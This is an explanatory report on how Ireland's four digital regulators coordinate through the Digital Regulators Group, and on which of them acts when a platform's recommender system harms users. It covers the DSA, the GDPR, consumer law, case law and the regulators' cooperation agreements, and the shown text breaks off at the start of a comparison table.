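# Coimisiún na Meán and Ireland's Digital Regulators Group

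## What is the Digital Regulators Group, and what has it done?

The Digital Regulators Group (DRG) is a forum in which four Irish public bodies coordinate their work on the digital economy. The members are Coimisiún na Meán (CnaM), which regulates broadcasting and online safety; the Data Protection Commission (DPC); the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC); and the Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg). The group dates from 2022, according to *Digital Ireland*, the National Digital and AI Strategy 2030 from the Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister). Its stated aims are to support a coherent approach to digital regulation, share expertise, engage with Government and support wider cooperation among regulators.

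Irish law divides the regulation of online services among these bodies by subject, so a single service can concern all of them. When someone buys a toy through a phone app, for example, ComReg oversees the phone contract, the DPC oversees the app's collection of personal data, and the CCPC oversees the safety of the toy and the honesty of the seller. If the app also has a video feed containing illegal material, that concerns CnaM too.

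### The four members

Coimisiún na Meán, Irish for "media commission", is the youngest of the four. It replaced the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland (BAI) on 15 March 2023, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Structure of Coimisiún na Meán and focus for year one* (2023). The Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 established it. It regulates broadcasters, video-on-demand providers and online platforms established in Ireland, and it also funds Irish media. The 2022 Act is the basis for its binding Online Safety Code for video-sharing platforms. Its online work is also based on two EU regulations, one on terrorist content and the other, the Digital Services Act (DSA), on the duties of online intermediaries and platforms. It has been Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that coordinates enforcement of the DSA, since February 2024, according to its first full-year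 report on that role (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises how organisations, including companies, public bodies and sports clubs, use personal data. Its functions come from the Data Protection Act 2018, which gives further effect in Ireland to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It handles complaints, opens inquiries and imposes fines, and it also covers electronic direct marketing and the use of personal data by law-enforcement bodies. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its fines since May 2018 at €4.04 billion. Once a court confirms a fine, the money goes to the central exchequer, which funds the DPC separately. The DPC has had three commissioners since October 2025, up from one a few years earlier.

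The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC), set up under the Competition and Consumer Protection Act 2014, enforces competition law, consumer law and safety rules for non-food products. Its online work is mostly about trade, and includes acting against sellers who mislead buyers and influencers who hide that a post is an advertisement. It also enforces three articles of the DSA that apply to online marketplaces, including the duty to collect information about traders before they can sell. When the four regulators described their remits in September 2025, the CCPC was also preparing to oversee people's access to data from connected products, such as smart-home devices, under newer EU rules.

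ComReg, set up under the Communications Regulation Act 2002, regulates telecoms and post. Its consumer work covers bills, contracts, coverage and switching providers, and it sets wholesale obligations for the companies that own the networks. According to Arthur Cox's *Digital Infrastructure*, an authorised officer who suspects a breach of these obligations can refer the operator to an independent adjudicator under a 2023 Act. In August 2025 an officer referred Eircom over its charges for access to its ducts, the underground pipes that carry cables. Of the four regulators, ComReg has the least to do with what a platform shows its users.

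### Why Irish regulators matter to the whole EU

Much EU digital law follows the "country of origin" principle, under which a company operating across the EU answers mainly to the authorities of the member state where it is based. Many of the largest technology companies chose Ireland. In June 2025, 15 of the 25 very large online platforms were based there, according to the summary of a talk by John Evans, CnaM's Digital Services Commissioner, in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #107 Irish Regulator Builds a Safe and Trusted Online Environment* (2025). A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it for extra duties. According to the same summary, CnaM's share of complaints against online platforms across Europe was about 80%. These figures are from mid-2025, and the total of 25 changes as the Commission adds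 and removes services.

AI companies have also set up European headquarters in Ireland. According to the Department of the Taoiseach, they include eight of the leading providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other AI products run on.

The DPC has the longest experience of this position. Under the GDPR it is the lead authority for any company whose main EU establishment is in Ireland, but in cross-border cases it must submit a draft decision to its counterparts in the other countries concerned for review. In April 2025, after those counterparts had agreed, it concluded an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China and fined the company €530 million. Other European regulators sent the DPC 1,015 requests for assistance that year. CnaM's position under the DSA is different, because the European Commission supervises very large platforms' compliance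 with their heaviest duties.

### From a joint statement to a standing group

The earliest public record of the four regulators acting together on digital policy is a joint statement of 1 February 2022, available as ComReg's *Regulators welcome National Digital Strategy* (2022). The BAI, the CCPC, ComReg and the DPC issued it in response to an earlier government strategy. They argued that digital regulation cuts across the old sectors, since people shop, communicate and publish in the same places online, and that regulators therefore needed to be able to cooperate. They also looked forward to "formal structured engagement" with the senior officials who handle digital issues across Government. The statement does not use the name Digital Regulators Group. Its date is consistent with the official founding year of 2022 but does not establish the month.

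CnaM replaced the BAI in the group when it took over the BAI's functions in March 2023. Two months later, Helen Dixon, then Data Protection Commissioner, listed it among the "so-called" digital regulators at an event that Arthur Cox wrote up. The number of people involved is small. Garrett Blaney of ComReg and Brian McHugh of the CCPC spoke for their organisations in the 2022 statement and still did so in 2026. Jeremy Godfrey, who heads CnaM, had earlier chaired both the CCPC and ComReg, according to CnaM's published biography of him. These ties must make informal contact easier, but they don't give the regulators a legal right to exchange confidential files.

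ComReg calls the group "a forum which provides for collaboration". Neither this description nor the one in the Strategy mentions a statute that creates the group or gives it powers. Inquiries, fines and binding codes remain the responsibility of the individual members. In the Strategy, the Government undertakes to explore measures that would let members share information across the group, which suggests that membership does not already give them that right. For now, agreements between pairs of regulators allow some information sharing.

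Less is public about how the group runs. It has a secretariat and meets regularly with the Senior Officials' Group on Digital Issues, the civil service committee. Neither the group's public guide of 2025 nor its joint statement of 2026 names a chair, gives a timetable of meetings, or mentions minutes or a work plan. Britain's equivalent, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), is easier to follow from outside. Its *2024/25 Annual Report*, the fourth, links to the forum's terms of reference and came out alongside a work plan for the following year.

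Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes part in the International Network of Digital Regulation Cooperation through the Digital Regulators Group. Every six months, the network brings together the coordinating bodies of Australia, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to compare how each keeps its digital rules coherent.

### The Short Guide and where it sends complaints

The group launched its most practical product, the two-page *Short Guide to Digital Regulation*, on 30 September 2025. The guide is meant to clarify common queries, according to the Data Protection Commission's launch notice, *DRG produces 'Short Guide to Digital Regulation'* (2025). The first page describes the four regulators. The second explains where to take a complaint, mostly through examples, which ComReg reproduces on its website.

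| Regulator | Examples of complaints in the guide |
|---|---|
| CnaM | Difficulty reporting content to a platform; removed content and suspended accounts; online advertising; recommender systems and "for you" feeds; terms and conditions without protection for children |
| DPC | A website that ignores a request for a copy of one's data; marketing emails that continue after an opt-out; deletion of a social media account and its data; a child's picture posted by a sports club |
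| CCPC | A product that catches fire; a refused return; a subscription that renews itself; an influencer who conceals that she owns the brand; a marketplace seller with no contact details |
| ComReg | Overcharging; a wrong contract price; loss of service or coverage; a delayed switch or a lost phone number |

The guide also advises people to report illegal or harmful content to the platform first, and to contact the emergency services if content threatens someone's life or safety. People with a personal data issue should first contact the organisation that holds the data.

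This sorting is by type of problem, so complaints about one company can go to three different regulators. Even within advertising, general complaints about online ads go to CnaM, an influencer's undisclosed interest in a product goes to the CCPC, and unwanted marketing emails go to the DPC. Recommender systems, the automated systems that select and rank what each user sees, are listed only under CnaM, even though they usually run on personal data. Listing them under one regulator is probably right for a member of the public who wants one address to write to, but it doesn't show what happens when a complaint raises two kinds of problem.

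Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Services Act complaints process* includes a jurisdiction check, after which CnaM passes complaints about the marketplace articles to the CCPC, complaints about the special duties of very large platforms to the European Commission, and complaints about a company based in another country to that country's coordinator. CnaM follows this procedure under the DSA, not as part of the Digital Regulators Group.

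### Staff, skills and the letter of December 2025

The four regulators have been concerned about resources from the start. In the 2022 statement, Dixon said that regulators had to be able to hire people with the right abilities. By May 2023, they had invited tenders for a study of the skills regulators need now and in future, and of the job market in which they compete for those skills. Dixon hoped the results would encourage the Department of Public Expenditure to relax its restrictions on recruitment. No findings from the study appear to be public.

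On 9 December 2025 the heads of all four regulators wrote jointly to John Shaw, an assistant secretary general at the Department of the Taoiseach. The letter became public through a freedom of information request, and The Irish Times quoted its main passages on 28 January 2026 in *Technology watchdogs warn Government they are under-resourced in face of growing workload*. Godfrey, Blaney, McHugh and Des Hogan, the DPC's chair, argued that several major EU laws had significantly enlarged their remits. Ireland's role in enforcing those laws, they wrote, "cannot be delivered without an adequate level of resources". They asked for adequate funding for each regulator and for "a clear commitment from relevant departments" to provide more resources, particularly at senior level. They also argued that Ireland could remain a regulatory hub of choice for digital companies only if its regulators were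 properly resourced.

The quoted passages include no figure for the request, in euro or in posts, so it is hard to judge how large the shortfall was. The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) own figures give some idea of the pressure. Its funding rose by about €1 million, or less than 4%, to €29.12 million in 2025. New cases, which include requests for advice as well as complaints, rose 45%, from 11,091 to 16,160. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of the year and concluded 11,734 of the cases, 12% more than the year before. It adds that many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complicated.

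CnaM was growing much faster, though from a low base. Digital Watch reports that it had gone from 40 staff to just over 200 by June 2025 and hoped to reach 300 within six to nine months. Just over half of its staff at that point supported online safety work. This growth suggests that the Government had not been ignoring the regulators and that the new duties were large.

A spokesman for the Department told The Irish Times that senior civil servants had discussed the request with the four regulators in December, and that the Government was committed to seeing them "sufficiently resourced". The spokesman did not give an amount or a date.

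### The National Digital and AI Strategy 2030

Three weeks after that report, the Government published its new strategy, which the Department of the Taoiseach announced in a press release dated 18 February, *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026). The Strategy contains 90 numbered "deliverables", each with a timeline and a lead department. Number 66 is to "Support the enhancement of the Digital Regulators Group and its Secretariat", in order to deepen collaboration across agencies. The accompanying text suggests that enhancement could mean shared publicity campaigns about the regulatory landscape and regular contact with outside stakeholders to anticipate problems.

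Several neighbouring entries matter as much to the four regulators. The Government will ensure that they have enough resources and can recruit in time (number 61), and will work with the group and education providers on specialist skills (number 63). Number 64 concerns simpler procedures, such as a single channel for reports that now go to several authorities. The Government will also review Ireland's digital regulatory structures as a whole (number 65), which could in principle change the group's make-up, and explore information-sharing (number 67).

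Under number 62, the Government is to engage with the group "to encourage an approach that enables innovation and competitiveness", while respecting each member's statutory independence. These aims are in some tension. The regulators supervise companies that matter a great deal to the Irish economy, and privacy campaigners have long accused the DPC of being too soft on them, a charge it rejects. A government may reasonably want predictable regulation, but how it engages with the group will affect how independent the group looks from abroad.

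Entries 61 to 67 all have the timeline "Ongoing", and none has a sum of money attached. But in the same chapter, the Government set a deadline of August 2026 for the AI Office of Ireland, the coordinating body for the EU's AI rules.

The Department of the Taoiseach notes that the group will also keep its membership under review so that it reflects which bodies hold digital functions. One possible addition is the electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, which is not a member but has shared responsibility for the EU's rules on political advertising with CnaM and the DPC since October 2025.

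The four regulators responded on 27 February 2026 with a joint statement, which the CCPC (2026) published with a comment from each head. They welcomed the promise to strengthen the group and "in particular" the promise of resources. Three of the four heads mentioned resources again in their own comments, while Blaney of ComReg wrote about cybersecurity and resilient infrastructure. Godfrey went furthest, reading the Strategy as a commitment to give regulators "the resources and powers we need". That reading is generous, because the Strategy promises sufficient resources without defining what is sufficient, and on information-sharing, the power most relevant to the group, it commits the Government only to explore the options.

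## Which regulator acts when a platform's recommender system causes harm?

The four regulators' *Short Guide* directs complaints about recommender systems to CnaM, which enforces only part of the law on these systems. For the largest platforms, the European Commission alone enforces the duties that deal most directly with harm. The DPC supervises the use of personal data to rank content, and the CCPC can act if a service's design misleads consumers. ComReg has almost no role.

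### The DSA's rules on ranking

| DSA provision | What the platform must do | Which platforms | Who enforces it against a company based in Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters in its terms and, if it offers several options, let users switch between them easily at any time | All but small companies | CnaM; for very large platforms, the Commission as well |
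| Article 28 | Take proportionate measures to keep minors safe and protect their privacy; show them no adverts based on profiling | Those open to minors, except small companies | CnaM; for very large platforms, the Commission as well |
| Articles 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year, including how the recommender system affects them, and reduce them | Very large platforms | The Commission only |
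| Article 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling | Very large platforms | The Commission only |

Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) explains that a feed based on profiling learns from what users like, interact with or spend time on. Systemic risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing as well as the spread of illegal content, so a feed can create a systemic risk even if every video in it is legal. Article 28 is vaguer, but the European Commission published guidelines on it in July 2025, which advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see and less on what their behaviour suggests.

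Article 56 sets out the division of powers shown in the last column. Under the country-of-origin principle, a company's home country normally has exclusive power over it. For very large platforms, the Commission has exclusive power over the extra duties, including those in Articles 34, 35 and 38. It shares power over the other duties with the home country. Once the Commission opens proceedings over an infringement, the national authority can no longer pursue it. Until then, CnaM is "in the frame", as Helen Dixon said at the event that Arthur Cox wrote up.

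The split is awkward because only the Commission can decide whether a very large platform offers a feed without profiling, while CnaM can decide whether users can find the setting for it. Smaller platforms do not have to offer such a feed.

Ireland also divides enforcement of the DSA between CnaM and the CCPC, but this division matters less here because none of the articles the CCPC enforces concerns ranking. Under the two bodies' agreement of May 2024, which the CCPC publishes, the CCPC enforces Articles 30, 31 and 32, and CnaM enforces the rest of what falls to Ireland. Those three articles require online marketplaces to identify their traders, design their sites so that traders can comply with the law, and give consumers certain information. So when the Commission opened a case against the fashion retailer Shein, partly over the transparency of its recommender systems, CnaM had a role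 as the national coordinator, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Fashion platform Shein faces EU probe* (2026).

### Personal data, consumer law and ComReg

The GDPR has no article on recommender systems. At the same event, Dixon described it as a technology-neutral law of principles, without clear-cut rules for platforms. The DPC therefore has to apply general duties to recommender systems, and four of them matter most.

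A platform needs a legal basis under Article 6 to use someone's watch history to rank videos. It might rely on the user's consent, its contract with the user or its legitimate interests. The contract is a doubtful basis because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case discussed below, that personalised content did not appear necessary for providing a social network. Consent is difficult with children because in Ireland a child under 16 needs a parent's authorisation to give it to an online service.

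Processing must also be fair. In September 2023 the DPC fined TikTok €345 million over its handling of children's data and found, among other things, that pop-up screens had nudged children towards less private settings. The DPC added that finding to its draft decision after other European authorities objected and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, ruled on the dispute.

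Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into a service's design and default settings. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Whether showing someone a video can be such a decision is contested. Businesses objected to applying Article 22 to recommender systems, but the EDPB's position in the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) is that this possibility "cannot be excluded", notably where the consequences for the person can be serious. A regulator relying on this cautious wording would probably need evidence about a particular user or group of users rather than about feeds in general.

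The relevant consumer law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which Ireland implements mainly through the Consumer Protection Act 2007. The directive prohibits practices that mislead or pressure consumers into a "transactional decision", which the European Commission's 2021 guidance interprets broadly enough to include a decision to keep scrolling through a feed. The CCPC could therefore take an interest in a free video app, although its usual work on traders and influencers is quite different. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), partly because the directive predates personalisation and what the proposal calls the "data and attention economy".

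ComReg enforces none of these rules, and its limited duties involving platforms do not cover a feed's effect on viewers. It regulates messaging and calling services as electronic communications, mostly lightly, and enforces the EU's net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring one platform's traffic over another's. The Government's 2024 outline of a cybersecurity law would also have made ComReg responsible for the security of social networks.

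### When is a manipulative design outside the DSA?

Article 25(1) of the DSA bans platforms from using interface designs that deceive or manipulate users, often called "dark patterns". To prevent double regulation, Article 25(2) excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. In Ireland, the same kind of dark pattern can therefore be regulated by CnaM, the DPC or the CCPC, depending on what it gets the user to do.

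In some cases, it is easy to tell which law applies. Consumer law applies if a false countdown hurries someone into buying shoes. The DSA applies if a confusing menu discourages people from reporting illegal content, and Coimisiún na Meán (2025) opened investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn partly on that basis in December 2025.

A hidden switch for turning off profiling is harder to assign to one regulator. It restricts a choice that the DSA gives users, which is a matter for CnaM, but it also keeps personal data flowing to the platform for profiling, which is a matter for the DPC. In its report on the consultation about the guidelines, the EDPB (2026) explains that it revised an example to focus on designs that manipulate people into providing personal data, or more of it. A platform could argue that its hidden switch fits that description, so the GDPR covers it and the exception to Article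 25(1) defeats CnaM's case. CnaM could answer that the user is choosing how videos are ranked, and that the data is a side effect. CnaM's argument seems better where the platform would collect the same data anyway, but no court appears to have settled the point. CnaM has a safer case under Article 27(3), on easy switching, which has no equivalent exception.

### Why the Online Safety Code leaves recommender systems out

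CnaM once considered going further than the DSA. Its December 2023 consultation on a draft Online Safety Code for video-sharing platforms also set out possible supplementary measures, including a duty to publish and follow a safety plan for recommender systems. Keeping profiling-based feeds off by default was the element that drew most attention.

The final Code, adopted in October 2024, has no such measure. CnaM explained that the DSA already deals with recommender systems. Legal risk was another reason, because the DSA fully harmonises the rules on online intermediaries and a platform could have challenged a national rule on recommender systems. John Evans of CnaM later said, in the talk summarised by Digital Watch, that the Code deals with content, such as videos promoting self-harm, and the DSA with systems.

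Article 38 requires a very large platform to offer a feed without profiling, but the platform may leave the profiled feed on until the user changes it. A rule that switched the profiled feed off by default would have protected people who never open the settings, who must include many children.

It is hard to know whether such a rule would have survived in court. X challenged parts of the Code as it stands, and in July 2025 the High Court found that they did not conflict with the DSA, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. That is encouraging for CnaM, but the ruling did not cover recommender measures, and the court certified the case for appeal in January 2026.

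### A worked example

Suppose a 14-year-old in Cork uses a video app. The app counts as a very large platform, has its EU base in Dublin and falls under the Online Safety Code. It ranks videos by her watch history, and after she lingers on a few sad clips, it starts to recommend videos that promote self-harm. The app has a feed without profiling, but the setting to turn it on is four menus deep.

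| Authority | Provision | Possible finding | Maximum fine | Who else could rule on the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | DSA Articles 34, 35 and 38 | The app failed to assess or reduce the risk to minors' mental health; the option without profiling exists only on paper | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | CnaM and the DPC |
| CnaM, under the DSA | Articles 27(3), 28(1) and 25(1) | The switch is not easily accessible; the feed is unsafe for minors; the interface manipulates users | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | The Commission, which can take over; the DPC and CCPC on the hidden switch |
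| CnaM, under the Online Safety Code | Rules on harmful video content | The app does not do enough to keep videos promoting self-harm off the service | 10% of relevant turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater | The Commission, as a systemic risk |
| DPC | GDPR Articles 5, 6, 22 and 25 | No valid legal basis for profiling a child; unfair design; poor default settings; possibly an unlawful automated decision | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater (2% or €10 million for Article 25) | The Commission and CnaM |
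| CCPC | Consumer Protection Act 2007 | The hidden switch misleads consumers | Set by a court: €60,000 for a first conviction on indictment; up to 4% of turnover in the countries concerned after EU-coordinated action | CnaM and the DPC |
| ComReg | None | None | None | None |

The authorities overlap most on the hidden switch, which all of them except ComReg could examine. Three of them could take an interest in the ranking itself. If the app has inferred from the girl's viewing that she is depressed, the DPC might also treat that inference as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

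The Code has the highest percentage in the table, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) gives for breaches of any part of the Code. But under the Code, CnaM would be dealing with the videos. Most parents would ask why the app kept showing them to her, and that question falls mainly to the Commission under Articles 34 and 35. CnaM could try to address it through Article 28 if the Commission had not opened its own case.

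A platform would not necessarily pay every fine in the table, because EU law restricts punishing a company twice for the same conduct. In *bpost* (C-117/20, 2022), which concerned a Belgian postal company fined by two regulators, the Court of Justice accepted parallel proceedings if the rules make the duplication foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties are proportionate. Regulators that fail to coordinate therefore risk having a fine overturned in court.

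### What the EU court requires when powers overlap

The leading case on how regulators should coordinate is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the Court of Justice decided in July 2023. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had ordered Facebook to stop combining users' accounts with data about them from other websites and apps without their consent. The authority treated the practice as an abuse of a dominant position, partly because it considered Facebook to be breaching the GDPR, which the authority does not enforce. Meta argued that only data protection authorities could decide whether Facebook was breaching the GDPR.

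The court disagreed, holding that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. Because EU law obliges public authorities to cooperate sincerely, the competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If one has, the competition authority may not depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If the position is unclear, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority and may have to wait for its decision. It can go ahead if the data protection authority raises no objection or fails to reply within a reasonable time. The court noted that the Bundeskartellamt had contacted the DPC and two German authorities, and that none had objected.

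This is a sensible compromise. It lets the authority with the stronger case proceed while keeping one interpretation of the GDPR, but it leaves "reasonable time" undefined.

The judgment concerned competition law, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the DSA in Guidelines 3/2025, adopted for consultation in September 2025 and in final form on 17 September 2026. It argues that DSA and GDPR authorities should consult each other whenever one must examine whether conduct complies with the law the other supervises. In the worked example, CnaM would consult the DPC before deciding whether the hidden switch was an unfair use of personal data. The guidelines cannot bind CnaM or the Commission, but the underlying duty of sincere cooperation binds both because it comes from the EU treaties.

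Thirty-three organisations and individuals responded to the consultation, over half of them companies or business associations. DOT Europe, an industry group, called the point about cooperation "a very important statement" but complained that the guidelines' procedural basis lacked transparency. Several others said the EDPB had not worked closely enough with the European Board for Digital Services, where the DSA's national coordinators sit. The EDPB then met that board and added material on recommender systems to the final text.

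Under the final guidelines, a very large platform should present its profiled and unprofiled feeds equally, without nudging users towards profiling. It should keep a user's choice until the user changes it, and stop profiling the user for recommendations while the unprofiled feed is on. After businesses asked it to acknowledge the benefits of profiling, the EDPB added that not all recommender systems pose risks. In the case of the girl in Cork, the guidelines would mean the DPC could also investigate what the app does with her watch history after she switches to the unprofiled feed.

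Consultation may be slow. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in its summary of the 2025 draft that a data protection authority consulted in this way should tell the DSA authority if it intends to start the GDPR's cross-border procedure. In Ireland, CnaM could then have to wait while the DPC sought agreement from its counterparts across Europe. The Irish regulators' cooperation agreements have their own clauses on consultation and on deferring to another regulator, but they cannot shorten that procedure.

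### The investigations so far

The investigations that CnaM opened in 2025 dealt with X's handling of complaints and with the tools for reporting illegal content on TikTok and LinkedIn. None concerned recommender systems. CnaM's first investigation under the Online Safety Code, opened in September 2026, concerns age checks and parental controls on X.

The two investigations that do concern recommender systems are both into Meta. CnaM opened them on 5 May 2026, one for Facebook and one for Instagram. They closely resemble the hidden switch in the worked example. CnaM is examining whether users can easily choose and change their feed, under Article 27(3), and whether the interfaces manipulate them away from the feed that doesn't use profiling, under Article 25(1). The investigations don't cover Article 38 because only the Commission can enforce it. Four organisations, including the digital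 rights network EDRi and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, had complained about the issue a year earlier, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026).

Coimisiún na Meán reported close cooperation with the Commission and with coordinators in other countries. Its announcement does not mention the DPC, even though the case is about avoiding profiling based on personal data. The two may well have spoken privately. If CnaM finds a violation, Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, estimated that the fine could be up to $12 billion per violation, based on Meta's revenue the year before.

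The Commission has taken the cases about harm. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its "highly personalised" recommender system and features such as infinite scroll (Law Society of Ireland, *EU urges TikTok to change 'addictive' design*, 2026). In July it warned Meta that it had not adequately assessed and reduced the risks of Facebook's and Instagram's endless feeds (The Irish Times, *EU warns Meta over Facebook and Instagram's addictive feeds*, 2026). On 6 November it issued another preliminary finding against TikTok over its non-stop stream of personalised videos, some of which it believes could damage mental health and body image (O'Donovan, *'Rabbit hole' TikTok feeds violate digital rules, says the European Commission*, 2026). It also widened its December 2023 investigation into X's recommender systems in January 2026. Preliminary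 findings are not final decisions, and the companies can contest them.

CnaM's Meta cases face a more basic dispute about whom it may investigate. In July 2026 the High Court allowed Meta Platforms Inc, the American parent, to challenge both investigations, as Echo Live's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* reported. The parent argues that CnaM had no power to investigate it because its Irish subsidiary is the sole provider of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The outcome may affect the size of any fine, because the DSA's maximum fine depends on the provider's turnover.

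Elon Musk and X Holdings made a similar argument about the investigation into X's complaint handling, and lost in November. Mr Justice Barry O'Donnell lifted the stay on the investigation and noted that they could raise the same issues again if it ended with a decision against them, according to Irish Legal News' case report *High Court*. He meant the ruling as a "form of lead judgment" that would allow shorter judgments in other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk's 'lead' challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026). The ruling makes Meta's challenge look weaker, though it is unclear whether he had that case in mind. Meta's challenge was due back in court in October, and no outcome appears to have been reported by early December.

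## What do the cooperation agreements allow the regulators to do?

The four regulators form six pairs, three of which have a recent published agreement. The agreements allow the regulators to consult each other early and exchange information where the law already permits it, but give them no new powers over companies. The CCPC's agreements with CnaM and ComReg also provide for forbearance, which means that one regulator chooses not to use its powers in a matter because another is already acting on it. CnaM's agreement with the DPC does not provide for forbearance, although these two regulators have the most to do with social media feeds.

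### The legal basis

Section 32 of the Broadcasting Act 2009 allows CnaM to make an agreement with any body established in Ireland if this helps it to do its work effectively. The current wording is in Revised Acts' *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), part of the Law Reform Commission's collection of updated statutes. CnaM must give a copy of each agreement to the Minister and to the Joint Oireachtas Committee, a committee of both houses of parliament. Publication is optional and needs the consent of every party.

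Section 32 leaves the contents of an agreement to the parties, but section 45 of the Digital Services Act 2024, the Irish statute that supports the EU's DSA, sets requirements for any agreement between the CCPC and CnaM. According to Revised Acts' *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024), such an agreement must allow them to share information, allow each to refrain from acting, and require them to consult before they decide identical issues. Section 45 does not oblige them to make an agreement, but if they do, the CCPC must send the enterprise minister a copy within a month. Any legal limits on disclosure that bind the regulator sharing information also bind the one receiving it.

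### The agreement between CnaM and the CCPC

The CCPC signed the agreement on 21 May 2024 and CnaM signed it two days later. The text, which the CCPC publishes, covers only the two bodies' work under the DSA and the 2024 Act.

Each regulator agrees to consult the other early on anything that might have significant implications for it, and to share drafts that mention the other or cover matters of mutual interest. They may also lend each other expertise. Either regulator may notify the other of information relevant to its work, but is not required to.

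Coimisiún na Meán and the CCPC intend to share information and transfer complaints through AGORA, the EU's information-sharing system for DSA authorities. A complaint about an online marketplace can therefore reach the CCPC by the same route whether it comes from Ireland or another EU country.

Before it can forbear, or stand back from a case, a regulator must be satisfied that the other is performing DSA functions in the same matter. It must then notify the other of its intention and give it a chance to respond. After that it may inform third parties, which could include the company. The agreement sets no deadline for the response and has no rule on whether a regulator that has stood back can return to the case. The clause probably has limited use, because Irish law already divides the DSA's articles between the two bodies, so they will seldom be pursuing the same breach.

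The wording makes consultation compulsory when CnaM and the CCPC would both have to decide an identical issue. Suppose a shopping app also has a video feed. CnaM would check whether the app explains its ranking, and the CCPC would check whether it identifies its traders. Small companies are exempt from both duties, so each regulator may first have to decide whether this company is small, and they could disagree. The 2024 Act also allows the agreement to specify categories of similar issues that require consultation, but the agreement leaves the two bodies to identify those categories as they go along.

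The agreement covers only DSA matters, which leaves a gap. In the earlier example of the girl in Cork, the CCPC could pursue the hidden switch under the Consumer Protection Act 2007. The agreement's forbearance and consultation clauses would not apply to that case, even if CnaM were examining the same switch under the DSA.

### The agreement between CnaM and the DPC

CnaM and the DPC signed their agreement almost 17 months later, on 16 October 2025. The signatories were the three data protection commissioners and CnaM's commissioners for online safety and digital services, Niamh Hodnett and John Evans (Data Protection Commission, 2025). Its legal basis is the general power in section 32 (Coimisiún na Meán, *Cooperation Agreement signed with Data Protection Commission*, 2025), so no statute prescribed its contents.

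The text on the website of Coimisiún na Meán covers all the statutory functions of both bodies, including the Online Safety Code. It identifies four initial areas of common interest:

- upholding the rights of children
- promoting public awareness of what each regulator does
- providing support and information on queries and complaints
- driving consistency in digital regulation

The two regulators can change this list by agreement. Most of the activities that follow from it are modest, such as joint publicity, workshops, and exchanges of best practice or information about IT tools. Officials must meet at least twice a year, as under the CCPC agreement. The DPC's Head of Inter-Regulatory Affairs and CnaM's Director of Regulatory Operations are the contact points.

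The clauses on sharing information are more cautious. Each regulator "will endeavour" to notify the other if it has relevant information, which is slightly stronger than the CCPC agreement's "may". But neither is obliged to share information, and either can attach conditions case by case. The DPC remains bound by the confidentiality rules in section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018, and CnaM by those in section 36 of the Broadcasting Act and Article 84 of the DSA. The sender must mark confidential material with a security classification, and a recipient that wrongly discloses it must tell the sender without delay.

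The DPC also has its own exception, which lets it withhold anything if sharing it "might be inconsistent" with its obligations under the GDPR, including the procedure for agreeing cross-border decisions with other European authorities. "Might" is a low bar, and nearly all of the DPC's cases against large platforms are cross-border. CnaM could therefore reach its own decision about an app without having seen the DPC's draft decision on it. The exception is reasonable because the draft also concerns authorities in other countries that have not signed an agreement with CnaM, but it applies to the cases in which CnaM would most want to know the DPC's view.

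### What the joint statement on children tells companies

Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission issued a joint statement, *Advancing the safety of children and the protection of their personal data* (2025), on the same day as the agreement. It deals with four kinds of measure that raise both safety and privacy questions: age assurance, recommender systems, parental controls and default settings. Companies have to design each of them to balance protecting children from harm against protecting their data.

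Its firmest message is that companies should not use safety rules as an excuse for breaching data protection rules, "or the other way around". For example, a platform should not tell CnaM that the GDPR prevents it from checking ages, and then tell the DPC that safety law forces it to collect a copy of every user's passport. The regulators consider "safety-by-design" and "data protection-by-design" compatible, although they concede that balancing the two may be difficult.

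The statement says that parents can play a vital role, but it makes companies responsible for providing age-appropriate experiences. It also welcomes the Commission's guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, including their point that assessing the effects on children's rights can help a platform review its risks. The regulators promise to clarify where their rules overlap and to take "effective action" against services that do not comply.

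The statement does not specify how much data a company may collect for an age check or how long it may keep that data. It creates no new duty and sets no deadline. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission describe their future work mainly as sharing insights on emerging risks and producing educational material together. The statement is useful mostly because a company can no longer expect one regulator to accept the other's rules as a defence.

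### The two agreements compared

| Matter | CnaM and CCPC, May 2024 | CnaM and DPC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
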